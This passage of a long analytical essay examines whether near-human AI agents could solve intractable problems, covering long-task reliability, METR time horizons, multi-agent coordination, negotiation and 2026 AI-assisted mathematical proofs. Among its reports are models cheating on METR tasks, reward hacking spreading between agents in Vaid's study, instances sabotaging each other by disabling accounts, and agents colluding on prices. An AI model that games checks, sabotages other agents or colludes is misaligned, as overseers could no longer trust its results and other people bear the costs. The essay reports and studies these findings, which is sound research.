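| 1 hour | 80 | 87 hours |

In this model, these checks matter much more than speed in determining whether long work is possible. Without them, an agent a hundred times as fast would cut the 82,000 hours to 820, which is still five times as long as the slow agent needs with ten checks.

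Checks also take time. If each one takes an hour, checking after every hour of work brings the total to about 174 hours. Checking about every three hours gives the lowest total, about 138 hours.

The checks also have to be very reliable. If they miss one failed stage in ten, the chance that ten accepted stages are all sound is 39 per cent, and for a hundred stages it is about one in 14,000. The three-hundred-year project contains 75,000 eight-hour stages. For an even chance that every one was sound, the checks could miss only about one failure in 100,000. Real projects can tolerate more missed failures, because people often find an old error and repair it, as Aschbacher and Smith did. Software that verifies mathematical proofs comes close to the required reliability, but nobody has a comparable way to check the choice of a research direction.

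The figure of 160 hours also depends on each new attempt having a fresh chance of success. Suppose instead that the agent can always do half of all eight-hour stages and can never do the other half. Its measured half-life would be the same, but repeating a failed stage would achieve nothing, and only about one project in 1,000 would consist entirely of stages it could do. METR's data fall between these extremes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of cases where METR ran the same agent on the same task several times. The runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. An agent that fails a stage therefore often needs a different method or a person's help more than another try.

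According to Zhao, Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant and concluded in 2026 that it probably falls as a task goes on. Researchers model this fall by adding an exponent k, which makes the chance of success 2^(−(t/h)^k). The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is smaller. One set of estimates puts k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people. If the half-life is still eight hours, the unchecked 80-hour project succeeds about once in 32 attempts when k is 0.7, but about once in five when k is 0.37.

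However, Zhao proves that curves of success against task length cannot establish that the failure rate falls during a task. If half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of two hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 32 hours, an agent will finish 45 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 36 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its failure rate seems to drop steeply after eight hours because it has already failed nearly all the hard tasks by then, even though the rate within each task never changes. The low figure for people may be partly due to the same effect, so it is weak evidence that people recover from their errors better than machines do.

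Zhao also tested whether a step becomes harder when it belongs to a longer task. In four experiments with two openly available reasoning models on an artificial task, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the *first* steps, even though these were the same in both versions. The largest cause was that the longer task came with longer lists. If the same is true of real work, dividing a project into stages would help more than Ord's model implies, provided that the agent doing one stage did not have to read all the others.

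### How long agents can work now

METR measures something very close to Ord's half-life. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR gives agents more than a hundred software tasks with known or estimated human times, then fits a curve of success against the logarithm of task length. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself runs, which may be much less.

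Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days. Using a revised set of tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. But agents are far from reliable at these lengths. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80 per cent success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50 per cent. A constant failure rate would make it only about three times shorter, so agents failed more of the short tasks than Ord's original model predicts.

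By 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the tests to measure precisely. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model released two and a half months earlier had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests include few very long tasks and that METR often has to guess how long people would need for them. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

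Cheating makes the figures even less certain. Metavert reports that in June METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The same problem would arise at every stage of a long project, because a check is useless if the agent can pass it without doing the work.

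That same month METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On a more open-ended research task, the model had made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first.

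METR's newest results, from November, appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. An agent working alone for months would need similar judgement to assess its own results.

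The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed METR's doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that the horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time can hide uneven progress.

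OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that the company's staff gave them and that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They did much better at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25 per cent). The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that, in OpenAI's earlier data, people had to step in on more than half of the *successful* tasks lasting four to eight hours.

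These results are well below what we would expect from METR's horizons. With a half-life of 12 hours and a constant failure rate, an agent should finish about 84 per cent of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's 46 per cent implies a half-life of about 2.7 hours, up from 1.4 in March. The half-life therefore roughly doubled in seven months, whereas at METR's 89-day doubling time it would have grown fivefold. Some of the difference may be due to researchers giving agents harder work as the agents improve, which would keep the success rate down.

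The gap is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares the companies' records with horizons he derives from models' general benchmark scores and METR's trend. At 80 per cent success, the derived horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. By his figures, OpenAI's actual horizon is about 12 minutes.

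Naam's comparison probably exaggerates how weak the agents are. Staff sometimes ask for things that nobody could do as described, and if more than a fifth of requests were like that, no agent could reach 80 per cent success at any task length. But the gap also fits Kwa and colleagues' 2025 finding that agents struggled with messy tasks without clear feedback. METR's software tasks are easier to score than most research, so results on them probably overstate how long agents can work without help on problems that people have failed to solve.

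### Planning for distant outcomes

An agent that made no mistakes could still be unable to see far ahead. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially. If the error doubles every d days, it is 2^(t/d) times as large after t days. As AI Impacts explains in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten doubling times, because 2^10 is about a thousand.

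Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. A thousandfold improvement in measurement would then extend the forecast by about 20 days. To extend it from ten days to ten years, meteorologists would need to improve their measurements by a factor more than 500 digits long. Greater intelligence could help them choose what to measure and build better models, but it could not supply measurements that nobody has made.

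Some things are more predictable. Astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead, because errors in the positions of the planets take millions of years to grow large. Planners often need only an average, and averages are often predictable even when details are not. No one knows whether it will rain in Oxford on a given day in July 2050, but that July will almost certainly be warmer than the January before it.

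People are also not necessarily close to the limit of how far ahead events can be predicted. Kaj Sotala argues this in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), using evidence from forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. They also did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information, so their advantage came from reasoning rather than better data.

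But those forecasts looked less than a year ahead. In an earlier study by Tetlock, experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Sotala also emphasises that people become experts only where they get quick and clear feedback. Weather forecasters get it every day, but someone making a plan for 2076 won't get it until then. An AI could practise on historical cases, but there are few comparable examples of any fifty-year policy, and they differ in many ways at once.

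A planner may not need to predict so far ahead, because correcting errors along the way takes much less foresight. The James Webb Space Telescope circles a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where small errors in its course double roughly every two weeks. Nobody could calculate where it would be in ten years if left alone. NASA keeps it in place with small engine burns, scheduled about every three weeks. An error grows to two or three times its size between burns, and then the controllers correct it, so they hardly need to predict further ahead for a longer mission.

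Correcting a plan along the way works only if someone can notice an error while it is small and still correct it. A government can adjust a tax every year, but it cannot recall an insect it has released to control a pest. Engineers who bury nuclear waste for 100,000 years cannot assume that anyone will be there to make corrections. Better foresight would be very valuable for decisions like these, but chaos may make it impossible.

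When frequent corrections are enough to keep a long project on course, people can make them too, and AI's advantage would come from monitoring the project more closely and never losing interest. That could be quite valuable, since human institutions often neglect long projects. But they often do so because the people who would have to pay for the projects will have left office or died before the benefits arrive, and a more patient adviser would not change that.

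## Problems that need many workers or many parties to coordinate

Some problems stay unsolved because too many people would have to act together. Workers on a large project may share a goal but lose track of one another's work. Governments negotiating a treaty may understand one another perfectly and still want different things. Near-human AI might do a lot to keep people informed, but conflicting interests are harder to resolve.

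### Why large groups are inefficient

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 10,000 people form about 50 million. If every pair talked for one minute a week, each person would spend nine minutes talking in the group of ten and almost 167 of the week's 168 hours in the group of 10,000.

Large organisations therefore pass information through managers. If each manager supervises ten people, 10,000 workers need four layers of management. A worker's report changes hands four times to reach the top, and a message to someone in a distant department may change hands eight times. Suppose managers lose a fifth of the remaining useful detail each time, because they summarise, misunderstand or leave out bad news. Then about 41 per cent of the detail in the report reaches the top, and only about 17 per cent of the detail in the message reaches the distant colleague.

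Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need training, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

### What copies of a model could share

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that passing knowledge from one person to another takes effort in organisations. Instances of one model could avoid part of that effort by exchanging full records of their work instead of summaries. Operators can also give every instance the same aim, whereas a human manager may protect a career or a department by hiding a failure.

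Agents cannot read everything either. If 10,000 agents each write 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) an hour, they produce 100 million tokens in that hour, and a working memory of one million tokens holds 1 per cent of that. If every agent reads every other agent's work, the total reading also grows with the square of the group's size. Large groups of agents therefore still need summaries, search tools or managers. Their advantage is that an agent can go back to the full record when a summary leaves something out.

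### Hayek's case against central planning

If AI can share and process much more information than people can, one system might be able to direct a whole company, or even an economy. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner made a similar proposal in the 1930s, that a planning board could set prices and production targets efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could collect the knowledge it needed. Much of that knowledge is about a particular time and place, such as which lorry will travel half empty tomorrow. It changes quickly, and the people who have it often cannot put it into words.

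In a market, prices let people act on such knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens Hayek's argument because it turns local and unspoken knowledge into data that a firm can move, and because it lets one decision-maker process more data. Walmart's headquarters, for instance, can now use sales records to decide what each shop should stock, something local managers once knew best.

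They also model the choice between central and local ownership. A firm has N local managers, and headquarters can process information about only K of their businesses. Central coordination makes a manager's investment λ times as productive. Without headquarters, the manager could still obtain a fraction α of the investment's ordinary value. Central ownership is sure to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

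With 100 managers and α at one half, central ownership is guaranteed to win if coordination multiplies productivity by at least about 15 when headquarters can handle ten businesses, or by at least about 1.5 when it can handle all of them. It may also win with smaller gains.

The conclusion depends on N staying fixed while K grows. If AI also creates more products, firms and decisions to coordinate, N/K may hardly fall, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machines will multiply the situations a planner has to consider. They also expect local judgement to remain valuable in rare cases with little data. Faster processing also does not correct false reports. For example, a factory manager who expects headquarters to raise her targets has a reason to understate what the factory can produce.

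Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life at Tufts University, accepts that one computer with the power of a million people would be better coordinated than those people. But he thinks enthusiasts underestimate how well people already coordinate. A city gets about the right amount of bread every day because thousands of producers respond to prices. Scientists build on one another's results through peer review and citations, and millions of speakers develop new vocabulary without anyone directing them.

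Coordination through prices is a good reply to the claim that people cannot coordinate a million workers. It is less convincing for work in which thousands of detailed parts have to fit together, because prices carry very little information. A high price for aluminium gives an aircraft manufacturer a reason to use less of it, but does not show how to redesign the wing. AI's advantage would probably be greatest in that kind of work.

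### How teams of agents perform

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving each arrangement the same computing budget. Teams did best at financial analysis, where several agents could search different sources at once. A team with a coordinator scored 0.63, compared with 0.35 for a single agent.

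Every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent on planning tasks from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a piece of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted it. A team might split these steps among three agents, which then used much of their budget on messages to each other.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams working without communication amplified errors 17.2 times, and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

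The equal budgets make this a strict test, because each member of a team gets fewer steps than an agent working alone. Someone trying to solve an intractable problem may be willing to pay for far more work if it helps at all. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested that case by giving every group six hours, regardless of its size. The agents had to rebuild large programs from scratch. They had no manager, so they chose their own tasks, announced them to the others and merged finished code into a shared copy.

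Averaged over five programs, a single agent's code passed 19 per cent of the tests, and the code of 128 agents passed 29 per cent. On one of the programs, Pandoc, the pass rate rose from 34 per cent with one agent to 51 per cent with 128, but only to 55 per cent with 1,024. Extra agents also saved time on Pandoc, where 128 agents passed 30 per cent of the tests within half an hour and eight agents took an hour and a half to reach that level.

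Many agents sometimes do better as several separate teams than as one large team. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave 100 agents 12 hours to find the best solution to a problem, with software to score each attempt. On all four tasks where they tried large teams, the best of ten separate teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent.

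Their explanation is statistical. If the scores of separate attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts has an expected score of

μ + σ × a_N,

where a_N is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. On a task that involved classifying the points of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula predicts 81.7 for the best of 100. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so it predicts 92.1 for the best of ten teams. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, and would need to average more than 92.1 to win.

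Large teams also tend to settle on one approach, because agents copy whichever solution is ahead. But Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each larger size. The forum index in the largest teams listed only new and unread posts, so better tools might improve those teams' results. The researchers' method also depends on software that can identify the best solution.

The type of task may explain why 1,024 agents were useful to Zhan and colleagues. A large program has thousands of functions that different agents can write, whereas a search for one best answer benefits from variety. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough.

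### Coordination costs among copies

Agents with identical software still spend a lot of time coordinating. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to run small organisations in which a chief executive could hire up to eight specialists, all instances of that model. Training rewarded every agent for the group's result, and agents could read one another's complete working records. These are the two main advantages that copies are supposed to have.

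On long tasks, coordination took up 12 per cent of working time with one specialist and 30 per cent with eight. If each line of communication takes a fraction c of an agent's time, n agents who all talk to each other each spend a fraction c(n − 1) of their time communicating. In a reporting tree, the average is 2c(n − 1)/n, which is always below 2c. With c at 5 per cent, 21 agents who all talked to each other would do nothing else, while the average in a tree would stay below 10 per cent. The tree fitted the measurements much better than the arrangement in which all agents talk to each other.

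The organisations became more hierarchical as training went on. On software projects, the share of new hires who were lead engineers rose from about 1 to 11 per cent. Unlike most human managers, the leads wrote much of the code themselves, and the others worked around it.

More specialists did not always improve the result. On open-ended research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, a single agent scored 0.185, organisations with four specialists scored 0.198, and organisations with eight scored 0.181. The clearest benefit was speed. Across 12 other sets of tasks, organisations took about a third of the time to match the average score of a single agent that thought for longer.

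Other studies have found limits at similar numbers of agents. In *AgentFugue* (2026), copies of one model searched the web together, and each copy's accuracy stopped improving once there were about five. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents stalled even though they could communicate, and 30 more proposals from each improved their result by only 1.4 per cent.

Coordination may become easier as developers train models for teamwork. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of 10 to 80 agents building a computer game. Agents running older models produced conflicting changes and abandoned most of them, especially in larger groups. Agents running some newer models completed more changes, but mainly by working in separate files. Only agents running the newest model, Claude Sonnet 5, both shared files and finished most of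 their work. All the games were bad, which suggests that poor coordination was not the only problem.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

Copies are easy to direct because they behave alike, but for the same reason they tend to fail together. In one run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Anthropic also found that agents managing a shared job queue all flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

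A thousand copies are therefore much less useful as independent advisers than a thousand people might be. If n estimates have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies are worth about five independent advisers, and a million copies are hardly better. The same applies to checking. A second instance may overlook an error for the same reason that the first one made it, so the very reliable checks that long projects need could be hard to get from copies. Operators can reduce the problem by using different models or giving instances different information.

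Groups of agents can also fail to use information that only one member has. Anthropic gave four agents some shared facts about a decision, which favoured the wrong option, and divided the remaining facts among them. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running other models 17 to 36 per cent. Human committees have the same weakness, and fast communication does not help if nobody recognises which fact is important.

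Bad methods can spread through a shared record as easily as good ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to use tricks to pass the test and to report any task they could not complete. In most experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

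Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among agents that saw the automated check accept a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats gave limited protection, as 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share ended at 12 per cent.

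Cheating does not always spread this way. None of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem in these networks cheated on it, and in a separate experiment Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. The setting was also unusual, since honest work could never pass and a teammate's cheat provided both working code and apparent permission. But agents working on an intractable problem could be in much the same position, because honest attempts keep failing and other agents may copy a false solution that gets past a weak check.

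### Finding a deal between opposed parties

Copies of an AI model share an aim only if people give them one. Anthropic told three instances of the same model to translate one program into three languages, without mentioning the other instances. They soon began to sabotage each other by disabling accounts and writing software to shut down the others' work. Instances of Claude Mythos 5 eventually reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

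In the real world, the conflicting aims would come from the systems' owners. Levine points out that corporations and states will design AI for conflicting purposes, including killing people.

Suppose a country would gain 100 from building a dam and its downstream neighbour would lose 60. Any payment to the neighbour between 60 and 100 would leave both better off than having no dam, so there is a surplus of 40 to divide. AI could help them discover this, or design a dam that reduces the neighbour's loss to 20 and so increases the surplus to 80. It could not make them agree on how to divide the surplus, because a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. If the neighbour's loss were 120, no payment would leave both better off. And if the upstream country can build the dam without the neighbour's permission, it may see no reason to pay.

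Experiments with AI mediators have mostly tested whether AI can help people find common ground. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the "Habermas Machine" in a study with more than 5,000 participants. Members of small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. The system drafted statements that it predicted the group would endorse, then revised them in response to criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of people acting as mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, endorsing a statement did not require anyone to give anything up.

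In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues tested bargaining itself in a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. Greater skill can therefore help the parties find gains and also help each fight for a larger share of them. Agreements can also harm outsiders. When Anthropic had agents play competing sellers, the agents colluded on prices, even after they could no longer communicate directly.

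### Checking compliance and making promises credible

Parties may also refuse a good deal because they expect the other side to cheat. If cheating brings a gain of g when it goes unnoticed and a loss of L when others detect it, a party does better to comply when the chance of detection is above

g / (g + L).

If a state would gain 10 by breaking an agreement undetected and lose 40 if caught, a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough to cancel the expected gain. AI could raise that chance by comparing satellite images, shipping records and sensor readings that human inspectors would never have time to study. A state could also use AI to hide violations, so the overall effect would depend on whether hiding or detecting was easier.

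The agents that Zarov and colleagues trained cooperated much more when they could punish each other. In a game where each agent could contribute to a common fund, they contributed 94 to 97 per cent of the maximum with punishment. Without it, contributions peaked at 81 per cent midway through training, fell to 31 per cent and ended at about half the maximum. Training agents to succeed as a group did not make them cooperate reliably in a new situation.

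Software could also make some promises more credible. Two parties might let each other inspect the instructions of their AI negotiators, or put money under the control of a program that pays when a sensor confirms delivery. Both methods require confidence that the owner cannot secretly replace the software. The same tools make threats more credible. If both countries in the dam example used negotiators that could not accept less than 30 of the 40, they could not reach a deal.

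### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, show how these difficulties can combine. States decided in 2013 to discuss such weapons under a United Nations convention and began talks in Geneva the next year. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to develop rules within two years, but they have not yet decided whether the rules will be legally binding.

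Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons, but major arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International reported in *'Killer robots'* (2026). The talks involve 128 states and operate by consensus, so a single state can block a decision (Le Poidevin, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, 2026). At one meeting, Russia held up much of a day by objecting to the rules of procedure (Stop Killer Robots, *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo*, 2024).

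AI might have shortened some of this negotiation. Diplomats spent years on definitions, such as how much human control a weapon needs, and a capable system could have drafted and compared hundreds of versions in a day. But better wording would not have changed the main disagreement. The most reluctant states already have the technology, so under binding rules they would have to give up more than other states.

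Checking compliance would be hard too. A drone that a person flies and one that chooses its own targets can look identical, and a software update can turn the first into the second after the inspectors leave. So inspectors would need continuing access to military software, which few governments would accept. AI could help examine the software, but only once a government agreed to share it.

The supporters could go ahead without the objectors. Campaigners and sympathetic governments did this in 1997 with a treaty banning landmines. More than 160 countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Five members that border Russia have since withdrawn because they feared a Russian attack.

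## Open problems that AI has solved, and what they have in common

The argument's third premise, that near-human AI could solve problems people have failed to solve, was mostly speculation until recently. In 2026 AI systems settled several of the most famous open questions in mathematics. They also helped factor record-breaking numbers and found a new enzyme system in DNA databases. These systems do mathematics far better than a typical person but still choose research directions badly. They are a reasonable test of the premise, although people guided much of the work.

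### Two proofs about fluid flow

People use the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense. But nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

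OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company worked on the problem. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, while others looked for a blowup. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and shared the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started.

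The proof in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow for every positive viscosity. In each flow, a vortex spirals inward and stretches into an ever thinner thread, spinning faster while its energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows.

A blowup without any outside force is a stronger result. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof of such a blowup, made with heavy use of AI. The UCLA mathematician Terence Tao outlines their strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge and Buckmaster computed an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it.

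Both proofs have machine-checked versions in Lean. An OpenAI model produced and verified the company's version in another 17 hours. However, Lean checks only the Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. The theorem still holds because Lean accepted a complete proof of it, but anyone who relies on the written proof has to check that separately.

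Neither proof is likely to change weather forecasting. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that computational fluid dynamics was already mature and that an answer either way would not transform it.

Credit for the proof is disputed. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had found a blowup in the Euler equations with an outside force. Tao (2026) called that work remarkable and noted that it contained significant AI input. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method the pair were using. OpenAI denies this and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work, though it acknowledges that the pair reached the forced Euler result first. The company could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.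 But according to Live Science, it said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model that found the proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

### What 880,000 agent-hours amounts to

OpenAI's ten thousand agents ran for 88 hours, which makes 880,000 agent-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is about 100 years of continuous running, but it isn't equivalent to a century of research by one mathematician.

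The total is probably too high. OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through, so fewer than 10,000 may have been working on Navier–Stokes for some of the 88 hours.

An agent-hour also produces much more text than an hour of human work. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem, roughly 148,000 per agent-hour. At three words for every four tokens, each agent wrote about 1,850 words a minute, twelve times the speed of ordinary speech. A person would have to talk nonstop for more than 1,200 years to produce as much as all the agents did. But a lot of that text must have repeated other agents' work or led to nothing useful.

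A mathematician with a hundred years could also learn from the failures of one decade in the next, which agents working in parallel could not do. The total does not measure how much human work the problem needed. Two mathematicians using AI proved the stronger, unforced result less than eleven weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

Axios reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the run in the "millions of dollars". If it cost $5 million, each agent-hour cost about $6, far less than an hour of a mathematician's time. If computing costs fall each year at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same run would cost about $5,000 in five years.

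### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and a formula known since the nineteenth century estimates how many there are below any number x. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, he thought, they all lie on a single line. If so, the formula's error is never much more than

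√x × log x.

That limits the error to about one part in five million for primes below 10^20. Many mathematicians considered this the most important unsolved problem in their subject.

Anthropic had already reported that, earlier in 2026, an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic said Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2 per cent.

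Alpöge released a full proof, made with Claude, on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which he says that he chose the overall direction, set out to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and found the right place to apply them. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, Claude proposed how many times to apply a transformation that the argument uses repeatedly. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, with a result that OpenAI had just published, and ends on 16 November.

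Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, concludes that current AI could not have solved the problem alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. Alpöge's account supports this on the choice of direction, but it also credits Claude with dozens of surprising steps, so it is not obvious that either would have succeeded without the other.

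The result came much earlier than most people expected. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

Alpöge published no readable paper. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after four checks:

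1. The formal statement says what the Riemann hypothesis says. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main shared library, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

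The last check mattered more in 2026 than it would have before. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in software, including the programs that check proofs. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had just written a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the communities used it on Alpöge's code.

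Hundreds of papers had worked out what would follow if the hypothesis was true, and those conclusions are now theorems. The practical effects are small so far, partly because people had already acted as if it were true. Alpöge's method also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis, which guarantees that a fast test for prime numbers devised by Gary Miller in 1976 always works. But software has long used a randomised form of that test with a negligible chance of error.

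Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 940-page draft of a rival proof without AI, but there is not much dispute over it. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

### Focusing waves and exotic spheres

Waves can combine to form a sharp peak, but they usually soon spread out again. The 1991 local smoothing conjecture specifies how much gentler waves must look when averaged over time. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the company's models found a proof on 18 October and translated it into Lean the next day.

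The result also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, two other central conjectures, in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. Mathematicians did not settle its three-dimensional case until 2025.

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is the claim that any shape that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. Two shapes match continuously if one can be stretched and bent into the other, and smoothly if this can be done without creating creases or corners. Michael Freedman's work in 1982 settled the continuous version of the question, but nobody knew whether the smooth conjecture was true. Over decades, topologists proposed possible counterexamples, many of which turned out to be ordinary spheres.

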